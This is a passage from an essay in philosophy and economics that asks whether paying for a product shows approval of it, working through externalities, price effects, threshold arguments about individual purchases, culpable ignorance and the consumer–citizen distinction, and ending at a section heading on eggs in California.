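Many economists would call the first of these results a market failure. Sagoff argues that this idea is empty. If people are as rational as economists assume and do not bargain to change a situation, they must think the change is not worth the cost of bargaining. He sees no reason to treat that cost differently from any other. People in Vladivostok would pay less for Costa Rican pineapples if transport were free, but nobody thinks the market has failed because shipping costs money. If we treat bargaining costs the same way, every market is efficient, including one that destroys the climate.

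Sagoff thinks that this conclusion is absurd and that we should therefore stop using efficiency to decide environmental policy. He would rather regulate pollution on the grounds that it resembles assault or trespass.

Cookson (1996), in *Welfare Economic Dogmas*, replies with a distinction from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Production costs depend on technology and tastes and would be the same under any economic system, whereas the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements depend on how a society is organized, so a different policy may reduce them. No law can make the weedkiller cheaper to manufacture, but a rule against using it near streams might cost only $2 a bottle to enforce, and society would then lose $2 instead of $15.

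Sagoff doubts that governments can usually do this more cheaply than the people involved. He cites the legal and academic disputes over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and suggests that working out the cost of the pollution could have exhausted the national treasury. He will sometimes be right. If the rule about streams cost $30 a bottle to enforce, it would be better to put up with the run-off. Cookson accepts that economists have to compare the alternatives case by case and cannot assume that public policies are always more efficient than markets.

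Even if Sagoff is right about bargaining costs, the sale still does more harm than good. Compared with no sale, its net benefit is $40 − $55, or −$15. Compared with letting the sale go ahead, bargaining to stop it has a net benefit of $15 − $20, or −$5. So the sale makes things worse, even though the people downstream would be foolish to spend $20 preventing it. Their failure to prevent it is no evidence that the sale is good. Sagoff is right that efficiency is no merit if every outcome has it, but the test in the fifth premise is more useful because some sales pass it and others do not.

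### Harm that works through prices

Suppose the gardener's purchase leads the shop to raise its price by $1 for the next 30 customers. Together they lose $30, and the shop gains $30. This is a price effect, a gain or loss that a sale causes others only by changing market prices. The gains and losses cancel out in dollars, but when the fish die, nobody gains what the people downstream lose. Economists therefore usually count external effects but not price effects.

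Many philosophers have also thought that we may ignore harm of this kind. *Market Harms and Market Benefits* (Wilkinson 2022) discusses three of them. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone with a cupboard full of handmade lace to sell, whose rival invents a way to make lace cheaply by machine. The invention lowers the value of the handmade lace but seems to violate no right of its owner. John Stuart Mill thought that people in general do better if competitors don't have to worry about disappointing each other. Dworkin compared us to swimmers in separate lanes, who may each try to win even if that means someone else loses.

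Wilkinson is sympathetic to these verdicts but thinks they depend on special features of the examples. Little is at stake, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same thing to the winner. In Bengal in 1943, by contrast, hoarders, panic buyers and speculators drove the price of rice beyond what many poor people could afford. About three million people died in the famine, although by Wilkinson's account Bengal had just produced its largest rice crop to date. Someone who hoarded rice may have meant no harm, and the people who starved were not trying to deprive him of food.

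Quinoa seemed at first to be a similar case, but its rising price greatly increased the incomes of quinoa farmers, who were among the poorest people in Peru and Bolivia. Until the early 2000s, few people outside those two countries ate quinoa. Then shoppers in rich countries learned how nutritious it was, and the price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770. Local people ate much less of it, and some commentators predicted widespread malnutrition. But the average quinoa consumer in Peru had about three times a farmer's income, and economists found that even local consumers, as a group, ended up richer because of the money coming into their communities.

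### How much a purchase moves

Wilkinson estimates how much money an extra purchase transfers from other buyers to producers by raising the price. If someone spends *S* on a product, the expected transfer *A* is approximately:

*A* = *S* / (*e*ₛ + |*e*_d|)

Here *e*ₛ is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1 percent, and |*e*_d| is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall. The price rises until extra production and other buyers' cutbacks together equal the quantity the new buyer takes. If neither production nor purchases respond much, the price rises a lot, and everyone else pays the higher price on every unit they buy.

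For quinoa the two elasticities are about 0.43 and 0.29, so spending $10 transfers about $13.90. Wilkinson calls this a minimum, but he also says worldwide demand is probably more responsive than the Peruvian estimate he uses, which would make the transfer smaller. On the logarithmic assumption, a dollar does three times as much good for the farmer as for a Peruvian consumer with three times the income. Moving $13.90 from that consumer to the farmer would therefore do as much net good as giving the consumer $27.80.

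Wilkinson imagines a shopper who likes wheat bread and quinoa bread equally and has to spend $10 on one of them. He argues that she ought to buy the quinoa, because buying wheat tends to take money from poor consumers and give it to richer producers. He also thinks that someone who is nearly indifferent between buying bananas and keeping the money is morally required to buy the bananas, because banana growers are much poorer than most people who eat bananas.

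The principle is more convincing than some of these applications. Wilkinson's estimate for $10 of wheat ranges from about $5 to $67, and he infers farmers' and consumers' wealth mainly from the countries they live in. China and India come first in his list of wheat producers, and many farmers in both are poor. Much of what shoppers pay also never reaches a farm. Banana producers and their workers get only 12 percent of the retail price, so by his estimate $10 spent on bananas at a grocery store transfers between $1.28 and $1.62 to them.

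Wilkinson argues that buying food at the market price doesn't show that poor people consent to that price, since they have to eat and have no real alternative. He also argues that a loss of a few cents each can matter a lot. Most people might not notice it, but a few would be left just short of what they needed for a meal or a medicine.

Price effects can make an outcome better or worse, but we can usually ignore them when the people who gain and lose are about equally rich. They matter when one group is much poorer, especially if its members cannot do without the product. Ng would leave such problems to taxes and benefits. That seems reasonable for gardeners who share a government, but it does little to help a Bolivian farmer whose customers live in Europe.

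### The one-in-25 chance

So far we have assumed that the gardener's own bottle costs the people downstream $55. But one bottle may be too diluted to hurt a single fish. Perhaps fish die only each time another 1,000 bottles have run into the stream, causing $55,000 of harm. Then 999 out of every 1,000 bottles seem to do no harm, and the gardener might conclude that hers is harmless.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using the example of buying chickens. Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 25. Every 25th purchase triggers a new order, and the other purchases have no effect on what the shop orders. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore 25 × 1/25, or one chicken, the same as if the shop replaced each chicken as it sold. By the same reasoning, the gardener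 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $55,000 of harm, so the expected cost is $55.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends a general version of this argument, in which chickens come in batches of *T* and each purchase has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering the next batch. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross have used the same reasoning about vegetarianism. Norcross supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people who each eat 25 chickens a year give them up. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference, but that difference would be 250,000 birds a year.

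Even if the shop behaves exactly as described, ordering more chickens may raise the wholesale price, and some other buyers will then eat fewer. We can calculate the size of this effect from the elasticities in Wilkinson's formula. For quinoa, the share of an extra purchase that comes from new production is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.29), or about 60 percent. The rest comes from other people buying less because the price has risen. So if buying a product is bad because of how it is made, the expected harm of one purchase is often smaller than the harm of making one unit.

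### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the threshold argument fails because we often know more than it assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbor buys the leftovers to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but the chance that one more customer will cross it is far below 1 in 5,000, because sales never get close to 18,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore almost zero.

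Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that passes its date and ends up as dog food or animal feed, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales at each stage. Ranchers also consider more than small changes in the price of beef. Those who lease grazing land from the American government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow. Even if one shopper somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly respond.

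However, slack does not always have this effect. Suppose the shop likes to keep five spare chickens, and orders 25 more whenever it is down to five. Every 25th purchase still triggers an order, so this slack changes when the shop orders but not how often. Richard is different because he prints the same number of shirts however many he has left.

Wilkinson gives a more general reply. Suppose bananas would cost $0.95 a kilogram if people bought 110 million tonnes in a year, and $1.05 if they bought 120 million. Somewhere between those quantities, the price has to rise by 10 cents in total. If slack in the system prevents most purchases from affecting it, the few purchases that do must affect it more. A shopper who has no idea where the jumps come should therefore expect her purchase to have the average effect. In the extreme case, there is a single jump and a kilogram has a 1 in 10 billion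 chance of causing it. (Wilkinson writes 1 in 120 billion, but the interval contains only 10 billion kilograms. The argument works either way.)

This reply depends on the shopper not knowing where the thresholds are. Budolfson would say that we know enough about supply chains to expect to be far from one. Wilkinson doubts this, because he thinks supermarket chains are so opaque, and the industries behind them so complicated, that only the most diligent experts have much idea where the thresholds are. A shopper who is told that most purchases have no effect has no more reason than anyone else to think hers is one of them.

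The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) raises another difficulty for Budolfson. It argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for a group not to bother. In Richard's case, if 1,000 more people each bought a shirt, he would sell at most 17,000 and would not print any more, so the 1,000 purchases would do no harm, individually or together. But if a group is large enough to have a serious effect, its members' purchases must have brought production closer to a threshold and then across it.

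Budolfson is right that we cannot settle the question by dividing the total harm by the number of buyers. We need to know whether production changes when sales rise or fall by a modest amount. If it does, as it seems to for most foods, one purchase has a real expected effect, though perhaps a smaller one than the simple argument implies. Budolfson's claim that switching off the lights at home saves essentially no power seems less plausible than his claim about T-shirts, because generators must keep adjusting their output to match what people use.

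### Helping without making a difference

Some harms may not have thresholds at all. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are in agony from thirst. Ten thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that someone will drive to the men. One pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to feel. But if everyone contributes, the men's suffering ends. Polluting a stream could work like this in reverse, with each bottle making the water imperceptibly worse.

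Asker (2023) explains in *The problem of collective impact* that Kagan and others think it is inconsistent to say that 10,000 drops make a difference but no single drop does, though Nefsky is unconvinced. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also argues that some problems of this kind have no thresholds, but he thinks consequentialists can still generally condemn people who fail to do their part.

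Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. As Asker states the view, pouring in a pint can help if, at the time, the men might go on suffering partly because too few people contribute, and might also get relief partly because enough people do. While the result is still open, each pint can be part of what determines it, but adding one would be useless if a machine were going to fill the cart anyway.

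Nefsky rejects the simpler answer that people should just join in good projects and stay out of bad ones. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passerby has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. Adding the quarter cannot buy another bar, so there is no point in adding it merely to take part. Under the simpler answer, someone with a pint of water could also contribute one drop and drink the rest.

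In an earlier summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes the resulting obligation as "imperfect". Given the harm that climate change does, people should often enough avoid driving or flying, but they need not avoid it every time. On this view, buying one bottle of weedkiller might not be wrong even if buying it every week would be.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo questions whether helping in Nefsky's sense gives anyone a reason to act, and Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by standards Nefsky has applied to other accounts. One of those standards is that the reason must be strong enough to outweigh a minor pleasure or convenience. Nefsky thinks a tiny chance of making a difference may not give a strong enough reason, but it isn't obvious why helping with no chance of making one would give a stronger reason.

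The dispute has limited importance for judging outcomes, whoever is right. If the stream would be just as bad without the gardener's bottle, her purchase did not make the world worse by polluting it, although she may still have had a reason not to contribute. A company or government deciding about a whole product does not need to settle the dispute. If 10,000 bottles produce $400,000 of surplus and $550,000 of harm, selling them makes people $150,000 worse off, even if we cannot trace any of that harm to a particular bottle.

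### Intended and foreseen harm

The buyer's intentions matter a great deal to whether she deserves blame, which is a separate question from what the sale does to other people. Many philosophers think it is worse to aim at harm than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. For example, a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people nearby will die, seems to act less badly than one who kills the same number of people to terrify the rest.

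But aiming at something else does not excuse every side effect. The pilot needs a good enough reason to destroy the factory. If the gardener knows about the stream and buys the weedkiller anyway, she is at least inconsiderate, though not malicious, because she imposes a $55 loss on other people for a $40 gain that she and the seller share.

A purchase meant to do harm can also do good. Someone who believed the early reports about quinoa might have bought it hoping to hurt Peruvians. He would have deserved blame for that, but his purchase would still have helped the farmers. Schmidtz, crediting Jason Brennan, makes the more familiar point that meaning well does not guarantee doing good.

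It is less clear whether a motive can make an act wrong or only shows something bad about the person. Wilkinson considers the objection that people who shop to change prices are acting like vigilantes, because they should leave redistribution to legislatures. This implies that it is permissible to buy quinoa for its taste but wrong to buy it to help poor farmers. Wilkinson finds that hard to believe, and notes that on many moral views motives do not directly affect whether an act is permissible.

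### Innocent, careless and chosen ignorance

Most buyers who do harm don't know they are doing it. If a gardener's weedkiller runs off into streams and even the manufacturer never discovered this, she could hardly have known, and we should not blame her. But if the label had a clear warning that she didn't bother to read, her ignorance is her own fault. How much we should blame her depends on how easily she could have found out, how serious the harm was and whether she had any reason to suspect it.

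Wilkinson thinks shoppers have little excuse for ignoring how their purchases affect prices, because they can read his paper instead of working out the elasticities themselves. This asks more of people than he suggests. Someone who buys forty products would need to know who makes each one, who else buys it and how both respond to the price, and economists' own estimates of these responses for wheat differ by a factor of more than ten. Reading a warning on a bottle about harm to streams is much easier. So innocent ignorance is probably more common about price effects than about harms that a label can describe.

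Some people avoid finding out whether their choices harm others. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment on this. In one version, participants could take $6 and leave another person with $1, or take $5 and give the other person $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, participants knew which option paid them $6 and which paid $5, but not which was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the $6 option was worse for the other person, most participants took it.

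The groups were small, and some participants may not have bothered to click. But laziness alone doesn't explain why people were so much more generous when they could not avoid the facts. Some apparently preferred not to know, so that they could take the extra dollar without feeling selfish. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined the results of many such experiments and found that about 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others.

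A gardener who turns the bottle around to avoid seeing the warning is like these participants. Reading it would have made her feel sorry for the people downstream, and she might have paid less, or nothing. But when we add up the effects of the sale, we should still count her benefit as $100, because the weedkiller works just as well on her path. We have already subtracted the $55 of harm to the people downstream, so reducing her benefit too would count that harm twice.

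The table compares her with three other buyers, on the assumption that each bottle costs the people downstream $55.

| Buyer | Total effect | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to spoil the stream | −$115 | Serious |
| Knows about the run-off and buys anyway | −$15 | Some |
| Avoids reading the warning | −$15 | Some, perhaps as much |
| Could not have known | −$15 | None |

The first total is lower only because we exclude what she would pay to satisfy her malice, which leaves $60 of production costs and $55 of harm. The people downstream lose $55 in every row. A buyer's innocence may excuse her completely, but it does not reduce their loss or increase her benefit from the weedkiller. Whether the seller deserves blame depends on what the seller knew.

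Ignorance also stops being an excuse once the person learns of the harm. Schmidtz describes an entrepreneur who discovers that the painkiller she sells is viciously addictive. If she tells her staff to fix the product or shut down, she may still count as having meant well, but not if she launches a cover-up. The gardener faces a similar choice when a neighbor tells her about the fish and she still has half a bottle left.

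## Telling wanting and valuing apart from moral approval

A gardener who knows about the dead fish may buy another bottle anyway and feel guilty about it, so her $80 doesn't show that she approves of the sale. Yet people often assume that nobody pays for what they think is bad, and conclude that a product with a million customers has a million people who approve of it. Those purchases are evidence that the product is good only if paying shows that buyers approve and their approval is some guide to what is good.

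### From desired to desirable

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill gave a famous argument from what people want to what is good. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is likewise that "people do actually desire it". He argued that because each person desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together.

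In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that Mill had made an obvious mistake. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, as "detestable" means worth detesting. People can have bad desires, so the fact that they want something does not show that they ought to want it. Moore added that Mill himself called some objects of desire better and nobler than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting a thing makes it good.

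Mill may not have held that idea. He wrote that answers to questions about ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) calls "proof" a misleading name for his argument. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, defends a reading on which Mill offered desire as evidence of value, much as sight is evidence of color. If a tomato looks red, we have some reason to believe it is red, although "red" does not mean "looks red to someone" and bad light could mislead us. Similarly, something we desire appears good to us, and that appearance is evidence that it is good, though other evidence may outweigh it.

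This seems the better reading, and it gives payment a modest role, as evidence of how a thing looks to the buyer. She may think the thing is good without thinking that buying it is. Sayre-McCord points out that someone can see a cake as good but not think it good that he should get it, perhaps because it would be better if someone else had it.

Mill's argument also supports a seller less than it may appear to. He tried to show that happiness is good as an end, whereas people want weedkiller as a means. On his view the weedkiller is good only if it adds to someone's happiness, so we still have to check whether the buyer is right about the moss. Mill also thought that people often keep choosing things out of habit after they stop desiring them, and that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". A man who renews a magazine subscription every year without reading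 the magazine may no longer see anything good in it.

### Wanting to want

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, discusses the desires people have about their own desires. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes his example of an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what he does. Rostbøll observes that this person must want the drug, because otherwise he would not be an addict. If he pays $50 for a dose, the payment is accurate evidence of a desire he would rather not have. Harsanyi's smoker Jack is in the same position.

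Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it faded. Pomona College's notes quote Frankfurt as saying that this addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", even though he would have taken it regardless of what he wanted to want. His willingness to pay $50 reflects much more of what he cares about than the unwilling addict's does. But he may still believe that spending the money on drugs wrongs his children, and take them cheerfully anyway.

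Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubted that desires about desires could play the role Frankfurt gave them. A desire to have a desire is only one more desire, and the person may not care about that one either. Watson instead distinguished what moves people to act from what they judge worth doing. He imagined a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. The player sees no value at all in doing this, not even a little that better reasons outweigh. People can also spend money on things they see no value in. Someone who has just lost an argument may buy a hat without ever having thought it worth buying.

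Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that he had failed to distinguish valuing something from judging it good. A person can sincerely judge an activity good without caring about it at all.

### What valuing adds

David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. He described an addict who wants his euphoric daze but hates wanting it. The addict doesn't desire ordinary sobriety, but he values it because he wants to desire it.

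According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the young Bertrand Russell tried three times to define "good" in terms of desire, first as what will satisfy my desires, then as what I want for its own sake, and finally as what I desire to desire. Moore attacked the last definition, arguing that we can know that we desire to desire something and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Lewis was more careful. He held that a thing is a value only if we would value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible, so in his view valuing a thing does not make it valuable. Even on an account that ties value closely to desire, then, what a shopper happens to want does little to show what is valuable.

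Samuel Scheffler argued in his essay *Valuing* that valuing involves more than any kind of desire. Someone who values a thing believes it is worthwhile, is prone to feelings about it, thinks those feelings are appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. A woman who values her garden is pleased when it flourishes and upset when frost kills her seedlings, and she treats a forecast of frost as a reason to cover them. She need not think her garden is morally good, or that everyone ought to have one.

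We should therefore distinguish four attitudes: wanting a thing, wanting to want it, valuing it, and morally approving of buying it. Any willing buyer wants the thing, at least in the sense that she prefers it to the money. The table gives an example of a purchase for each combination of the other three attitudes.

| Purchase | Wants to want it | Values it | Thinks buying it is morally acceptable |
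|---|---|---|---|
| A rose bush, by a gardener who is proud of her roses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ivory carving, by a happy collector who believes the trade pays poachers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olives, by a man trying to acquire the taste before he meets his in-laws | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cigarettes, by a boy who promised not to smoke but hopes to crave them like his friends | Yes | No | No |
| Rope, by a devoted climber who wishes she could lose interest now that her knees are failing | No | Yes | Yes |
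| Foie gras, by a cook who treasures it, thinks force-feeding geese is cruel and wishes the taste would leave her | No | Yes | No |
| Potato chips, by a man who is annoyed that he craves them | No | No | Yes |
| Heroin, by an unwilling addict who believes he is funding a gang | No | No | No |

Lewis would have to say that four of these people could not exist, since for him the first two columns can never differ. He might reply that the man with the olives wants the taste only to please his in-laws, and that the climber wants to be rid of her desire only because it now frustrates her. That reply may save his account, but it would not help anyone who treats payment as a moral verdict, because the last column varies even when the first two agree.

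The ivory collector is the buyer who poses the biggest problem for that argument. He is well informed, and his desire is lasting. He reads about carvings, insures them and would run back into a burning house for them. He also thinks that buying another one is wrong, but he buys it anyway. A dealer would be mistaken to cite this purchase as a sign of moral support, because the collector agrees with the dealer's critics.

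People like the collector are probably rare, and most buyers probably think their purchases are acceptable, as a defender could point out. But most buyers have never considered the question, and not having noticed anything wrong is weak evidence about a product whose harms happen out of sight.

### Ways of valuing that a price leaves out

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that we should value different things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a hammer, but we admire a painting, respect a colleague and love a child. A man who offered an enormous sum for somebody's child would be valuing the child in the wrong way, not valuing the child more than poorer parents value theirs. Anderson thought that prices suit things we properly value by using them, because their owners may wear them out, replace them or sell them to suit their own purposes.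 She drew on Kant's view that whatever has a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while what has dignity cannot.

Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, gives the example of a person who refuses to put a price on keeping a friendship. The refusal shows how highly the person values the friend, though an economist might record it as a missing answer. *The citizen and consumer perspectives* mentions a stronger claim by some philosophers and economists, that valuing the closeness of a friendship in money reduces its value.

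An obvious objection is that people often pay for things they love. A woman might pay a vet up to $3,000 to save her dog but refuse to pay $10,000 because she would lose her home. Though she has set a limit, we would not accuse her of treating the dog as a mere tool.

Anderson's claim survives this if we take the $3,000 to mean only what the woman would give up for the operation. It does not follow that she regards the dog and $3,000 as interchangeable, or that she would hand over a healthy dog for $3,001. A breeder who wouldn't grieve if the dog died might also pay up to $3,000 for the same operation, because he expects to sell the puppies for more than that. So a price can be a reasonable guide to what someone will sacrifice and still leave out most of what we would need to describe her attitude, let alone her moral opinion.

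### Consumers and citizens

Sagoff, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), argued that we act as consumers to get what we want for ourselves and as citizens to achieve what we think is right or best for the community. He offered himself as evidence. He had saved fifty dollars by having a couple of tickets fixed, then helped to vote the corrupt judge out of office. He bought drinks in disposable bottles and urged his state senator to ban them. He loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transport. He supported almost any cause that he thought would defeat his interests as a consumer, because he had contempt for them. (People who buy eggs from caged hens and vote to ban the cages may be doing something similar.)

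Sagoff quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who suggested that each of us is practically one person when shopping and another when voting. But Sagoff's main point is that the citizen's view is not a preference. If it were, an economist could say that Sagoff's preferences were inconsistent and ask which to count.

A shopper who says she prefers blue ink to black is reporting something about herself. Someone else may prefer black, and neither is mistaken. But a person who says that racial segregation is wrong makes a claim that could be true or false, and anyone who says segregation is acceptable contradicts her. To find out who is right, we have to look at their reasons. Asking what each would pay mistakes a moral claim for a preference. Sagoff observes that, likewise, no amount of money would make three the square root of six.

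Economists have tried to settle moral questions by measuring willingness to pay. Sagoff quotes a textbook's claim that there is an optimal number of abortions, and that opponents could eliminate abortion if they felt strongly enough to outbid everyone who wanted one. Other economists estimated the willingness to pay of people who demonstrated against the Vietnam War, to help judge whether the war was justified.

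Sagoff also notes that economists who believe policy should be efficient do not ask each other how much they would pay for this belief to prevail. They argue for it and expect other people to listen. Sagoff thinks that workers and environmentalists deserve the same treatment. He attended a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project and parents were terrified by reports of leukemia among local children. A speaker suggested that if the parents knew the scientific facts and were choosing in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. Even if the speaker was right about what they would choose, he had not answered their question, which was whether it was legitimate to impose this sacrifice on them.

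Sagoff has no general objection to markets and is happy to let them determine how many yo-yos and frisbees a country makes.

### Keat's reply

Keat agrees that treating moral judgments as preferences is a mistake, but he thinks Sagoff draws the line between citizens and consumers in the wrong place. Sagoff had asked his students whether they would visit a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in Sequoia National Park, and many were enthusiastic. When he then asked whether the government should allow it, almost all of them said no. Sagoff took this to show a conflict between what the students wanted for themselves and what they thought right for the nation.

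Keat suggests changing the experiment by asking the students to think about everyone else who would enjoy the resort. A student who does not ski might still think, as a citizen, that a good society gives people plenty of chances to have fun. People value consumption on each other's behalf, so the students would have to weigh two public values, wilderness and enjoyment. Choosing the resort would be no more selfish than rejecting it.

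This is a good correction. It means a critic cannot dismiss a popular product by saying its buyers were only acting as consumers, because their enjoyment also matters from the citizen's point of view. Citizens could also decide, after a debate, to settle certain environmental questions by willingness to pay. But they would need reasons for that decision, and adding up what each side would pay to win the debate would not provide them.

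Keat also separates two mistakes that Sagoff tends to treat as one. Suppose a factory pollutes a river. One resident says she will miss the beauty of the clear water, and another says that polluting a river is a desecration. The first is talking about her own well-being. If an economist asks her for a figure, he may be demanding something she cannot sensibly give, but he has understood that she is describing a loss to herself. If he asks the second resident what she would pay to avoid the desecration and records the answer as a loss to her, he has mistaken a moral judgment for a claim about her own well-being.

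Sagoff hoped that citizens would resolve such disagreements through tolerance, honesty and a willingness to listen. Keat doubts that these virtues are enough. Just as jurors need rules of evidence as well as patience, people arguing about a river need some idea of which considerations are relevant.

### Kopp's reply

The economist Raymond Kopp answered a later version of Sagoff's argument in the magazine *Resources* in 1993. He argued that economists can take moral views into account because people have preferences about their own behavior and society's, just as he prefers coffee to tea. In his view, people are better off when they act on their ethical preferences and worse off when they act against them.

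Kopp supports this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In George Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, Richard Dudgeon is willing to hang in another man's place. He says he did not act out of love or sympathy, and that he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's into it. Kopp concludes that Dudgeon acted as he preferred and "for his own personal benefit".

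That seems a strange way to describe a man going to the gallows. He might have felt wretched for years if he had let someone else die, but it is hard to believe that this would make him better off dead, and nothing in the play requires us to believe it. If we say that he must benefit because he chose it, then "people benefit from what they choose" becomes true by definition. Sagoff makes the same complaint about economists who define welfare as the satisfaction of every preference, whatever the reason behind it. They can no longer defend satisfying preferences on the ground that it promotes welfare.

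Kopp's better argument is that people limit what they spend on their principles and trade one principle off against another. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but he gives less in hard times because he also thinks he should provide for his children. Kopp is right that moral views and prices are related, though Sagoff sometimes writes as if they weren't. The share of their money that people give to a cause shows how they rank it among other claims on that money. Still, it would be odd for Kopp to conclude that famine relief had become less important because he gave less to it in a bad year.

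### Paying for a fish nobody will see

The case for treating payment as a moral judgment is strongest when the buyer gets nothing for the money. Suppose a quarry would destroy the only cave where a species of blind fish lives. The fish has no commercial use and no member of the public will ever see it, yet thousands of people offer money to save it.

Economists call this an existence value. Kopp credits his colleague John Krutilla with introducing the concept, and regards it as a way to bring ethical concerns into calculations that used to exclude them. The concept has practical uses under two American laws, passed in 1980 and 1990, that require those who release oil or hazardous substances to pay for the value of the natural resources they damage. If officials counted only the losses of fishermen and tourists, a company that ruined a remote bay might owe very little.

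The evidence suggests that many of these offers express moral views. Sagoff cites a survey in which most respondents attributed their concern for endangered species to ethical commitments and ecological beliefs, not to their own well-being. Another study found that ethical considerations were frequent and significantly affected the sums people offered. Sagoff adds that economists interpret survey answers as if respondents were asked about the warm glow they might get from paying, when they were asked what they would pay to protect whales, with no mention of a warm glow.

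In this case we can often infer moral approval from payment, because someone who gives $40 to save the fish very probably thinks that saving it is good. But if that is why she pays, her $40 is poor evidence that she benefits, like the money the man spent on a coat for a stranger. Sagoff presents this as a dilemma. If economists include moral commitments in their total, it no longer measures personal benefit, and if they exclude them, they leave out the grounds on which people usually argue about public policy.

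If we treat the total people would pay as a moral verdict rather than a measure of benefit, the verdict can change just because people have less money. Suppose the quarry would produce a surplus of $1,000,000, and 30,000 people offer an average of $40 each to save the fish. Their $1,200,000 exceeds the surplus, so we conclude that saving the fish is right. Then a recession halves what everyone can spare, but nothing happens to the fish and nobody changes their mind about whether destroying them is right. People now offer $600,000, while the quarry would still produce a surplus of $1,000,000 because it supplies a long-term contract, so by the same reasoning destroying the fish has become right.

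We could adjust the offers for wealth. If we assume that utility is logarithmic in wealth, a woman with $1,000,000 who gives $500 makes the same sacrifice as a man with $20,000 who gives $10, but her conviction has fifty times as much weight as his in the unadjusted total. The adjusted offers would better measure how strongly each of them feels, or at least how much they are prepared to give up.

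Willingness to pay would be an imperfect measure even of moral approval. Someone who thinks the quarry company has no right to destroy the fish may refuse to offer a cent, because they think nobody should have to pay a wrongdoer to stop. Keat reports that many people asked such questions refuse to name a finite sum. If analysts discard these answers, they lose some of the strongest convictions in the sample. If they accept an infinite sum, one respondent decides the result for everybody.

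Suppose we could solve all these problems and measure strength of conviction perfectly. Ten thousand other people offer $30 each to have the quarry built. They don't expect to work there or buy its stone, but they believe it is wrong to put a fish before jobs in a poor town. Their $300,000 brings the total for the quarry to $1,300,000, which exceeds the original $1,200,000 for the fish. The two groups disagree about whether a species matters enough to justify keeping people poor, and at least one of them is mistaken. Learning that one group cares more would not tell us which, because people have held false moral beliefs intensely and made real sacrifices for them.

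The best defense of treating total willingness to pay as moral evidence is that spending money shows sincerity. Someone who gives up a week's wages to protect a species of fish has probably thought about it harder than someone who ticks a box. If many people reach the same view independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement is evidence that the view is correct. This argument is respectable, but it supports counting people rather than dollars. Counting dollars would be justified only if people who offer ten times as much were that much more reliable, and neither wealth nor fervor seems to make people better judges of what a species is worth.

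People who bet that the fish will die out within ten years lose money if they are wrong, so they have a reason to study the cave, and the odds may be evidence about the fish's prospects. Donors to the fish fund, by contrast, get no reward for being right about the morality of saving it and no penalty for being wrong.

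## Evidence that people pay for what they vote against or wish did not exist

In 1976, Michigan voters behaved much as Sagoff did with his disposable bottles. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, report that 64 percent of them voted to require refundable deposits on beer and soft drink containers. At the time, less than 15 percent of the beer containers and less than 25 percent of the soft drink containers people bought were returnable.

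Economists call it a vote-buy gap when a majority votes against something that a majority buys. The gap would be hard to explain if people paid only for things they approved of. But it is evidence about approval only if the voters and the buyers are the same people and know what they are buying.

### Eggs in California

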